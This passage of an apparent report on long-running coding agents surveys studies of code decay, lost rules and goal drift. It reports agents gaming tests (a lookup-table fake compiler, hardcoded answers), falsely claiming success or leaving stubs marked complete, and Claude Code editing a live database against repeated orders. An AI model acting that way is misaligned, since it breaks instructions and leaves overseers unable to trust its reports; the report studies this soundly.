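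Misunderstandings also make the attempts less independent. An agent that wrongly assumes every client is in the salon's time zone may repeat the mistake in bookings, reminders and cancellations. If the average fault rate stays the same, this clustering makes a clean run more likely than the 13% above, but a run that goes wrong is likely to have faults in several places.

### One product built twice

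A large test suite can miss a fault that any user would notice within a minute. In *I built the same MVP twice*, Leonhardt describes two builds of a note-keeping program from the same 1,700-line specification. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version people can use.) He spent about a day on the first, using Claude Code and Codex for individual tasks and reviewing the results. He handed the second to Droid, an agent from Factory.ai, which worked alone for about four hours until its budget ran out.

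| | Build with regular review | Autonomous build |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of product code | 1,367 | 2,370 |
| Lines of test code | 1,317 | 6,015 |
| Test cases | 69 | 339 |
| Program runs | Yes | No |

The autonomous build had 4.6 times as much test code and 4.9 times as many test cases. Its command-line program didn't run because Droid had finished only 25 of 41 planned features and hadn't reached that one. But Droid had also marked a part as complete when two of its core functions were stubs. The edit function read a file, ignored the requested changes and reported success. The search function always returned an empty list.

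None of the 339 tests caught either stub, because they ran on a stand-in that kept files in memory, where both functions worked. Programmers often use stand-ins to make tests faster. Running the same tests on the real file storage would have exposed the stubs, but Droid never did this. The finished part had passed all 38 of its planned checks.

Leonhardt thinks the plan was the problem. Droid wrote 154 checks before it began building and never went back to check whether they left out something important. In his own build, a review by Codex found gaps, and he added tasks to the plan to fill them.

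He warns that this was a single run and not a benchmark of the tools. The builds differed in both the agent used and the amount of supervision, so the comparison can't show how much his attention contributed. It is also poor evidence of drift, since Droid closely followed a plan whose checks were too weak.

### A feature that broke seven times in thirteen days

Meiklejohn builds Zabriskie, an app for live-music fans, mostly with Claude Code. One feature checks every minute whether a concert has started and, if so, switches the concert's page from "scheduled" to "live". Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *The Feature That Has Never Worked* that this feature broke seven times in thirteen days.

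On the day of its release, the feature skipped every concert without recording an error because the server had no time zone data. Five days later, a mismatch between two data types stopped it from finding any concerts, and nobody noticed for two days. It later ignored concerts that lacked a start time or venue coordinates, and then duplicate concerts sent it to the wrong page. An unattended agent that trusted its tests and logs would probably have marked the feature as done on the first day.

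On 2 April, Meiklejohn told Claude Code that a band was on stage and its page was still wrong. Claude Code changed the page's status directly in the live database, although he had told it several times never to do that. This corrected the page but removed the chance to see whether the repaired code worked.

Meiklejohn hypothesises that when a situation seems urgent, the agent favours quick, visible progress over correct procedure. His log of 64 incidents gives this some support. He attributes 31 to a lack of testing before release and 19 to breaking a rule the agent knew, with some incidents in both groups.

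The evidence that urgency was the cause is weaker. Part of it is Claude's own explanation, given afterwards, which may not be accurate. Meiklejohn also didn't compare urgent requests with calm requests for similar repairs. He was directing the agent throughout and was usually the one who discovered that the feature had failed, so his report shows a failure of checking but not the effect of a person's absence.

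A month later, Meiklejohn had the same trouble with a redesign of the app's festival pages (*Babysitting the Agent*, 2026). The test report read "543 passed, 0 failed", but the page had a black rectangle at the top and cards that did nothing when he clicked them. False claims that something worked made up 11 of the 22 incidents he logged in one week and 16 of 34 in the next.

He had added 52 automatic safeguards in those two weeks. Each one blocked a particular mistake, but false claims of success still made up about half of the recorded failures. Because that figure covers only failures, it doesn't show how often the agent's claims of success are false.

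### How often agents game the tests

Deliberate gaming seems less common than honest failure, though it can be extreme. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming jobs, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for individual features, but not the tests that combined those features in ways the specification required.

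The agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests but often much lower on the hidden ones. Claude Code's gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on which of three outer loops it ran in, one of which was based on Huntley's. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size was only a rough predictor.

In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the harness kept it over the real one because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting the version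 with the highest score can favour gaming even if the model games the tests only occasionally.

Such exploits were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its commands didn't share the information needed for a combined query. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", but they say this database was not a deliberate hack, so the gap also reflects weak tests and lack of skill. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task.

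Unclear instructions may encourage agents to game tests. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial agents wrote expected test answers directly into their code at rates of 0% to 2.1% on one group of problems and 22% to 44% on another. The high rates appear to come from problems with ambiguous descriptions, where the tests may be the clearest guide to what the code should do. A vague product goal could also encourage this.

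### Passing the tests and passing a reviewer

Code can pass good tests and still be unfit to merge. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) describes a study in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, most of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and approved 68% of them. After adjusting for that rate, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes.

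Some changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, and others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so current agents might do better. But these tests came from the projects, so they should have been a stronger check than an agent's own tests.

Acceptance is higher in everyday use. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with agents, compared with 91.0% of human ones. The developers who submitted the agent-made requests may have chosen suitable tasks and discarded bad attempts first. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found lower acceptance rates for changes meant to make programs faster, at 54.4% for agents and 73.3% for people.

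A maintainer's approval doesn't guarantee that a change works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran 30 merged performance fixes that agents had written. Each fix had also changed the tests. Only 18 delivered the promised improvement, and 14 changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

### Is long autonomy mostly unnoticed failure?

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, the software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) says he thinks many reports of successful long runs come from people who haven't noticed the failures. He uses the term "silent failing" for when an agent fails at a task, declares success and builds the next task on the faulty result. He says that mutation testing usually reveals a high chance of undetected faults in such projects. He cites a web browser and a C compiler from experiments by the teams behind Cursor and Claude Code, and says that both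 products "didn't work".

That criticism is too harsh for the compiler. Zhao and colleagues ran it on *SpecBench*, where it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features. Its main weakness was failing to reject invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice.

But the compiler does support the idea of silent failure. It had passed every program in an established suite of more than 900, but that suite never checked whether a compiler rejects invalid code. Zhao and colleagues also say that people supervised the compiler's development continuously, which means they missed the fault too. Gorman gives no test results for the browser and no figures for his own mutation testing, though the low scores in *TestSuiteBench* make his general point plausible.

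He goes further, saying that there is no corroborated evidence anywhere of agents working reliably on their own for long periods, and that this may never be possible with this kind of technology. The evidence he cites doesn't establish that. In *TestSuiteBench*, the two best models built programs from specifications alone that passed about 92% of the reference tests. Whether that is reliable enough depends on which tests fail, since a salon could manage for a month with a broken gallery but not with broken bookings.

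## How code loses coherence as an agent extends it

A program can pass every test and still be hard to change. This may never matter in a one-off job, but an agent that works on a product for weeks keeps building on its own earlier code. *Coherence* is the degree to which a product's parts follow one design and serve one purpose. The parts can stop following one design even while the agent works faithfully on the right tasks.

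### Why a patch looks cheaper than a redesign

Suppose the salon has one hairdresser when the agent writes the booking function, so each booking records a time and a client but not a hairdresser. Then a second hairdresser joins. The agent could redesign the function to assign every booking to a hairdresser, but it would also have to change the calendar, reminders and cancellations. Or it could add a condition that lets two clients share a slot if one has asked for the new hairdresser. The condition takes a few lines, and all the existing tests still pass.

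Next the agent has to handle holidays, and then treatments that need both hairdressers. Each new condition has to fit with the earlier ones, but patching can still be faster than redesigning every time. Suppose a patch takes one hour, plus 15 minutes for every earlier patch, while a redesign takes five hours and lets the agent add each later feature in one hour. The twelfth patch takes 3.75 hours. A redesign at that point would take six hours including the new feature, so the agent patches again. The twelve patches take 28.5 hours in total, whereas a redesign at the start, followed by the same twelve features, would have taken 17.

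The redesign saves effort only on later work, which an agent that takes one item per session, as in Huntley's loop, has little reason to consider. The redesign also changes more working code, so it is more likely to break a test. The retry library's 13-parameter constructor probably grew this way, one convenient parameter at a time.

Patching is sometimes the right choice. If the salon never needs another booking feature, the redesign wastes five hours. But the agent has to guess which parts of the product will change, and it may not learn whether it guessed well until many tasks later.

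### A benchmark where agents inherit their own code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task in a program that people designed, so the agent never has to build on its own design choices. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 problems that require them to do so. Each problem has between three and eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196.

At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it gets new requirements and its existing code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. The requirements specify only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code. The agent sees some examples of correct behaviour but never the tests.

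One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version must find text in Python files. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++, the third must match patterns in the structure of the code, and the fourth must make automatic corrections. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python throughout the first version will have to undo them in the second and may face the same problem in the fifth.

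Orlanski and colleagues scored correctness in several ways. Under the strict score, a checkpoint counts only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests, and the core score covers only behaviour that the requirements state or show. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8% (29 of the 196 checkpoints), and the best isolated score, 28.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best core score, 67.3%. No model got through a whole problem without failing a test.

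The strict score is harsh. If an agent never repairs an error from the second checkpoint, it fails every later checkpoint too. Some hidden tests also cover unusual inputs that the agent has to infer from the requirements. A low strict score alone therefore doesn't show that the design got worse, so the researchers also measured the code.

### How to calculate erosion

*Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. The calculation starts with *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), a count of the independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a CC of 1, and each simple "if" adds one. Orlanski and colleagues combine CC with the function's length to get its complexity mass:

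mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. The square root gives length less weight than complexity. For a small booking program with three functions, the masses might be:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Cancel a booking | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Make a booking | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

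The total mass is 161. Only the function that makes a booking has a CC above 10, so erosion is 120 / 161, or about 0.75. If the agent splits that function into three, each with a CC of 5 and 36 lines, each new function has a mass of 30. None has a CC above 10, so erosion falls to 0, even though the program is eight lines longer.

The score can jump when a function crosses the threshold. If the agent had instead removed two decisions from the booking function but kept it at 100 lines, the function's CC would be 10 and erosion would again be 0. Such jumps matter less in a large program, where no single function dominates the total. Orlanski and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with thresholds of 8, 10 and 12 and three ways of counting length. The relationship between erosion and later cost or test results stayed much the same, which makes the trend across many programs more trustworthy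 than any one program's score.

A low score doesn't guarantee a good design either. An agent could cut a long function into arbitrary pieces and bring erosion to 0 without making the program easier to understand. The agents in the benchmark never saw their scores, so they had no reason to do this. An unattended agent with an erosion limit in its gate would have a reason to, and the score would become a less reliable measure of design quality (Goodhart's law).

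*Verbosity* is the share of lines that match a known pattern of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. The paper's version uses 137 such patterns. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 30 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 70 / 200, or 0.35. Verbose code can still work well for its owners. Hugging Face's popular Transformers library scores 0.451, largely because it repeats code for each family of models.

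### How quickly the code decayed

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the start and end of a problem, the average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

One example is forge, a problem in which Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool for managing computing resources. The tool's main function began with 38 lines and a CC of 13. After eight checkpoints it had 240 lines and a CC of 92, so its complexity mass had grown from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used a standard Python module to read the options a user types. Opus 4.7 later replaced this with a handwritten loop with two branches for each of seven options, though the branches all followed the same template and one short helper function could have handled all seven options.

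Orlanski's blog post on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex describes coding agents as "lazy patchers". Opus copied and pasted code until the program sprawled, while Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both produced "god functions", single functions that do far too much.

Programs written by people decay too. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each one's history.

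| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 (median) |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 (median) |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The two human percentages come from smaller groups, 196 repositories for erosion and 378 for verbosity. Agents were only slightly more likely than people to end with more verbose code, but their code got worse much faster. Popularity made little difference to the human figures. Average erosion was 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in projects with at least 10,000.

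Erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in human code, but the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's checkpoint adds substantial features to a small, new program. A sampled human commit might fix one line or come months after the previous sample. The human code also came from maintained projects, so the comparison may leave out code that became so tangled that its owners abandoned it. These differences make the exact ratio unreliable, though they seem unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

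Some of the newer human commits may include AI-written code, but this probably didn't distort the comparison much. In the 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, erosion rose by a median of only 0.014.

### What better prompts changed

The agents in the main test were told only to solve the problem and track software dependencies, so they may have written poor code because nobody had asked for anything better. Orlanski and colleagues tested this by giving three OpenAI models two other prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid bad habits such as oversized functions, deep nesting and needless defensive checks. The "plan-first" prompt had similar style rules and also told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

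| Model | Prompt | Strict score | Average erosion | Average verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
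| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start. With the anti-slop prompt, average erosion in GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's programs was below the human average of 0.34. But the prompts had little effect on the rate of decay. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code became cleaner between the first and last checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, though its strict score still fell slightly.

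The cleaner code did not pass more tests. GPT-5.5's strict score dropped from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt, a loss of 11 checkpoints. Some of that drop may be chance, because Orlanski and colleagues report only one run for each combination of model and prompt, and one early fault can make several later checkpoints fail. GPT-5.5's isolated score fell less, from 28.1% to 24.0%.

The wording of the anti-slop prompt may also have limited its effect. From the second checkpoint on, it included the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features/changes below". An agent that follows this instruction has little reason to redesign old code, even if the same prompt forbids oversized functions. The plan-first prompt had no such restriction and included an instruction to refactor, but it improved the code less. Neither prompt included a specific instruction to reconsider the earlier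 design before adding a feature, and the experiment had no separate clean-up sessions.

### Newer models on the same problems

The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, includes models released since the paper. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score, 16.3%, at its "XHigh" effort setting. That is 32 of the 196 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5.

| Model and effort setting | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
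|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, XHigh | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, XHigh | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, XHigh | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

Newer models write less redundant code, and GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at XHigh is below the average for human repositories. But verbosity scores from different dates may not be fully comparable, because the leaderboard lists 205 rules for spotting wasteful code, compared with 137 in the paper.

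Erosion has not improved as clearly. At their Medium settings, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both have higher average erosion than GPT-5.5 had at High. Higher effort reduced erosion in both newer models, but it cost roughly three times as much for Astra and four times as much for Opus 5.5, and Opus 5.5's strict score fell. The erosion figures are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether the newer models' code erodes more slowly.

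### When agents start from good human code

An agent might do better if people had already designed the program well. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven established open-source projects. The benchmark, originally called EvoClaw, has 98 milestones, each a group of related changes from a project's real history. Some of the original development periods lasted as long as 750 days, according to *EvoClaw*, a post by OpenHands, which makes one of the four agent frameworks in the test.

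The agent starts with the human code and receives a detailed specification for each milestone after finishing the milestones it depends on. Throughout, the agent keeps building on its own version of the project. For comparison, Deng and colleagues also gave agents each milestone separately, starting from the correct human code each time.

The agents scored over 80% on the separate milestones, but the best agent in the continuous test, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 38.0%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Because both conditions used the same milestones, harder tasks late in the sequence cannot explain the drop. The agents could do the individual tasks but had trouble when they had to build on their own earlier work.

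The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is closer to the lower one. *Recall* is the share of a milestone's new tests that the agent passes. *Precision* compares the number of new tests passed with the number of old tests that the agent's changes break. Suppose a milestone has 17 new tests, and the agent passes 15 of them but breaks 30 old ones. Recall is 15 / 17, or 0.88. Precision is 16 / 46, or 0.35, because the formula adds one to the successes to avoid dividing by zero. The score is about 0.50.

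This score penalizes damage severely. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones, and an agent can lose half its score by breaking 0.5% of the old tests. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the product is broken. But even a small share of broken tests can involve something vital, and the agents completed few milestones without any failures. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 13.4%.

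During a project, the agents added new features at a fairly steady rate while faults in existing features accumulated. Agents that read more of the code tended to score higher than others in the same framework. The worst results came from agents that edited the same files repeatedly and seldom ran the tests.

Deng and colleagues also used a model to trace the causes of the recorded failures in the Claude Opus 4.6 runs, including failures that spread to later milestones. The model attributed about 57% of them to logic errors, where the agent had the right aim but wrote faulty code, and the rest to missing parts or unnecessary changes. Ordinary unrepaired bugs may therefore explain much of the low score, and poor design may have made them harder to find or avoid.

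In both benchmarks, people decided what the agent should build and in what order, so the agents had almost no opportunity to replace the goal with one of their own. Their products still deteriorated. Lack of skill in maintaining code was enough to cause this without goal drift.

### HumanLayer's abandoned codebase

HumanLayer, which makes tools for software developers, had a similar experience with a real product. In July 2025 it tried letting agents write code that nobody read, according to AI Engineer's speaker page for the company's founder, Dex Horthy. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which the team supervised its agents lightly for three or four months and left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover.

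The program grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines. It had four separate processes that exchanged messages in several ways, and a very complicated system for tracking its state. When the agents could no longer solve a problem, Horthy had to investigate code he had stopped following. HumanLayer eventually archived the whole codebase. ZenML's *Engineering the Software Factory* (2026) reports that the company went back to human review and detailed planning before any coding.

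Horthy thinks the decay gets worse over time because agents imitate the code they read, so later code repeats earlier poor decisions. He also thinks models don't learn to avoid this because maintainable code is hard to reward during training. A test can confirm right away that a patch fixes a bug, but the patch may join two parts of the program in a way that causes a failure only months later. Both explanations are plausible, and the first fits Orlanski and colleagues' results, though their experiment does not isolate imitation as the cause.

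His broader claims go beyond this evidence. In Mastra's podcast episode *The Software Factory* (2026), he explains why a codebase that nobody reads deteriorates unnoticed after three to six months. (A *software factory* is an automated system in which agents write, test and release software.) According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, he also argues that no amount of work on the harness can make such factories succeed at scale.

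HumanLayer's experiment was a single run that began with 2025 models, and the team chose to leave bad code alone. A company that had its agents clean up the code regularly might have got further. Horthy also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because HumanLayer sells a platform that helps engineers keep control of agents' work. He does think coding agents are very good at well-defined tasks.

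Horthy has since run newer models on six problems from Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark. Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints by the strict standard, and two runs of Kimi K3 passed eight and seven. These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's because they cover so few problems. Horthy says the test is not statistically conclusive, though every model accumulated defects as the problems went on.

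### Does decay matter if only agents maintain the code?

People dislike a 240-line function because they have to hold it all in their heads. A language model can read one in seconds, and if no person ever opens the code, how it looks may not matter. Results from Orlanski and colleagues partly support this view. Agents did about as well at the next checkpoint with badly eroded code as with clean code, and the correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate there was −0.018.

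On the same benchmark, however, the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold between the start and end of a problem. The share of checkpoints at which agents passed all the core tests, which cover the behaviour stated most clearly in the requirements, fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The pass rate on the broader hidden tests of functionality fell less, from 62.7% to 57.7%.

Decay is only one possible cause, since later checkpoints may be harder and any program takes longer to read as it grows, however good its design. The cost of the next checkpoint correlated weakly with erosion (0.167) and much more strongly with the number of lines of code (0.502). For an agent billed by the amount of text it reads and writes, a program's size may be a bigger burden than its tangled functions. A loop that keeps adding features increases that burden even if each feature is well written.

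Deng and colleagues can partly separate the effect of decaying code from the difficulty of the milestones, because their agents attempted the same milestones with and without their own earlier code. In the first half of a project, the agents often needed fewer turns on their own code, at one point about 17% fewer, because they already knew their way around it. Towards the end they generally needed more, though some gave up early and others edited the code frantically. This is better evidence that accumulated damage makes later work harder, but the damage included bugs as well as poor structure. A clean test would give agents two programs that behave identically, one well organised and one eroded, and ask for the same new feature in each. Neither study did this.

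Agents could also discard the code and rebuild the product. This has become more realistic, given how well the two best models in *TestSuiteBench* built programs from specifications. But a rebuild needs a complete description of what the product should do. After weeks of unattended work, much of that description may exist only in the code, mixed up with the agent's mistakes. Rebuilding a live product also means keeping its customers and stored data. And agents may not choose to rebuild in time, as the late refactoring in Ou's experiment suggests.

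Decay could also lead to goal drift. Once the salon's booking code takes four times as long to change, an agent that favours quick tasks may build new pages instead. The two benchmarks cannot show whether this happens, because their agents never choose between tasks.

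## How the goal is carried from session to session

An agent that chooses its own tasks has to know what the product is for. In each new session, it can learn this only from text that the harness or an earlier session supplies, so the goal can change whenever a model rewrites that text.

### From the original instruction to the next session

The salon owner's instruction starts out as a few sentences in a nearly empty context window. After some hours, the window also holds thousands of lines of code, test reports and the agent's own comments. The instruction is still there word for word, but most of what the model now reads is about recent work.

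When the context window is nearly full, many harnesses *compact* it: a model summarizes the earlier work, and the agent continues from the summary. The summary can omit or change the owner's words. Because it is meant to help the agent continue, it will describe the half-finished page in detail but is less likely to repeat a rule from the first hour.

Notes and to-do lists outlast the session, but a to-do list holds tasks that an agent can finish, while some requirements apply for as long as the product is used. In a salon's booking app, for example, two clients must never get the same slot. If the agent lists this requirement only as "add a double-booking check", it will no longer be on the list of remaining tasks once the agent ticks that off.

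The next session starts from the notes and the code. In a loop like Huntley's, the agent also gets the original prompt again, which keeps the wording of the goal intact but doesn't ensure that the goal guides the work. If the prompt asks for a useful app and the task list has a loyalty page at the top, the agent may build the loyalty page because the prompt doesn't specify a next step.

### One instruction through three summaries

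Suppose the salon's agent works in one long session, and the harness compacts its context window three times without supplying the original instruction again. The texts below are invented.

| Text | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Build an app where clients can book appointments. Two clients must never get the same slot. Keep it small, and add a page only if clients ask for it." | |
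| First summary | "Building a small booking app for a salon. No double bookings. Add pages that clients would want." | The agent, not the clients, now decides which pages to add |
| Second summary | "Salon booking app. Double-booking check done, tests pass. Pages clients would want: gallery, price list, blog." | A lasting requirement has become a finished task, and "small" has gone |
| Third summary | "Salon website with booking. Gallery and price list done. Next: blog, loyalty scheme, second gallery." | Booking is now one feature of a website, and all the remaining work is pages |

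Each summary is a fair account of the previous text and the work done since, but an agent that faithfully follows the third one will build the wrong product. A reviewer who compared the third summary with the second would find little to object to, but one who compared it with the original instruction would easily see the difference.

Small losses add up quickly. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given requirement, the requirement has a 73% chance (0.9³) of surviving three summaries and a 12% chance of surviving twenty. If the losses are independent, all three of the owner's requirements have only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of surviving three summaries. These figures assume that a lost requirement never comes back, which is false if the harness supplies the original text again.

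### How often summaries lose a rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this kind of loss in seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each test gave the agent a rule, such as never sending email outside the company, then a long stretch of routine work, and finally a request that was easiest to fulfil by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, so the result didn't depend on grading by another model.

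No agent broke the rule when it could see the full history. After the history was summarized once, agents broke the rule in 30% of tests, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The rates for individual models ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

The agents seem to break the rule because it is missing from their summarised histories. A panel of three models checked 81 of these histories and judged that the rule had survived in 18. The agents never broke the rule in those 18, but broke it in 40% of the other 63. Chen also gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate fell to 0%.

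Whether an agent kept to its instructions depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. In a smaller test with three models, agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rule 7% to 13% of the time, whichever model continued the work. When GLM-5.1 itself worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule 53% of the time.

Three other results bear on long product runs:

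- Repeated summaries did more damage. Violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.
- Location mattered. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that these harnesses leave out of the summary. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for a rule in an ordinary user message and by 45 points for one in a memory entry.
- Arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, suffered far more than rules against things that the models already tend to refuse, such as reading a secret key. The increases were 50 and 6 points.

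"Keep it small" probably belongs with the arbitrary rules, because nothing in a model's training would lead it to keep a salon app small. But Chen deliberately used very short summaries. Summaries limited to 300 words kept 88% of the rules, compared with 23% at 15 words. The tests also ended with a direct request for the forbidden action, whereas an unattended agent would have to come up with the idea of adding the unwanted page itself.

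### Measuring drift in a trading simulation

An agent can also drift from its goal while the full instruction is still in its context. Arike and colleagues tested this with a simulated investment fund because trades give an exact record of what an agent pursued. They told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. High-emission stocks grew much faster than low-emission ones, so the agent couldn't do both. Each step covered one quarter, in which the agent received a budget, looked up emissions and traded.

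In one experiment, the agent kept the same goal for 30 steps while receiving news articles and emails favoring a different goal. For instance, a pension fund might complain that environmental investing was hurting retirees. None of these messages contained an order to change goals.

In another experiment, the agent had to switch goals by itself. Its lasting goal was to cut emissions, but the prompt told it to maximise profit until the fund held $5 billion. This profit phase lasted 2 to 64 steps. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached the target, sell its high-emission stocks and buy low-emission ones for the remaining 10 steps. Some runs included the articles and emails in the second phase.

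There were two scores, both from 0 to 1. *Drift through action* compares the share of available money that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal with the share in an undisturbed baseline run:

drift through action = baseline share − tested share

If the agent invests 90% of its money correctly in the baseline run and 65% in the test, it scores 0.25. Leaving money unspent also counts against it. *Drift through inaction* applies only when the goal switches, and measures stocks that the agent should have sold:

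drift through inaction = share of old-goal stocks at the end − the same share in the baseline run

An agent that ends with 40% of its portfolio in high-emission stocks, compared with 5% in the baseline run, scores 0.35. Negative results count as zero on both scores.

The four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024, so these are results for older models. With the goal stated plainly and the pressure constant, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the agent was told that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other.

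The more forceful prompt was less effective when the goal switched. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 steps, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs and only occasionally kept old ones for too long, even after 64 steps (roughly 90,000 tokens). All the models drifted more through inaction than through action. This matters for product building because an agent may have to remove something it built earlier or stop extending it.

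Forgetting doesn't explain all goal drift. At the end of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described both phases of its instructions and then said it was in "pure performance maximization mode".

### Why longer records caused more drift

A longer first phase puts more text between the instruction and the later decisions, and gives the model more examples of itself pursuing the temporary goal. To separate these two effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explained little of it.

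The researchers then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models most affected were broadly those that had drifted most in the original experiment. This suggests that models increasingly copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour as the context gets longer. The researchers call the evidence "only suggestive", because each correlation used five data points and most were not statistically significant. The drift score is also hard to interpret here, because an agent that copies nonsense can't place a trade and so gets a high score without pursuing any other goal.

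They also had models continue each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when continuing from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks when continuing its own record, but sometimes did when continuing GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not significant either, but they raised the question of whether a capable agent could pick up drift from a weaker one.

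### When a capable agent inherits a drifted record

*Inherited Goal Drift* took up that question in March 2026 with newer models in the same trading simulation. The researchers changed the score so that an agent could return to zero after a lapse:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total money

An agent with $80 million in the right stocks and $20 million in the wrong ones scores 0.2. If it sells the wrong stocks and buys the right ones, it scores 0.

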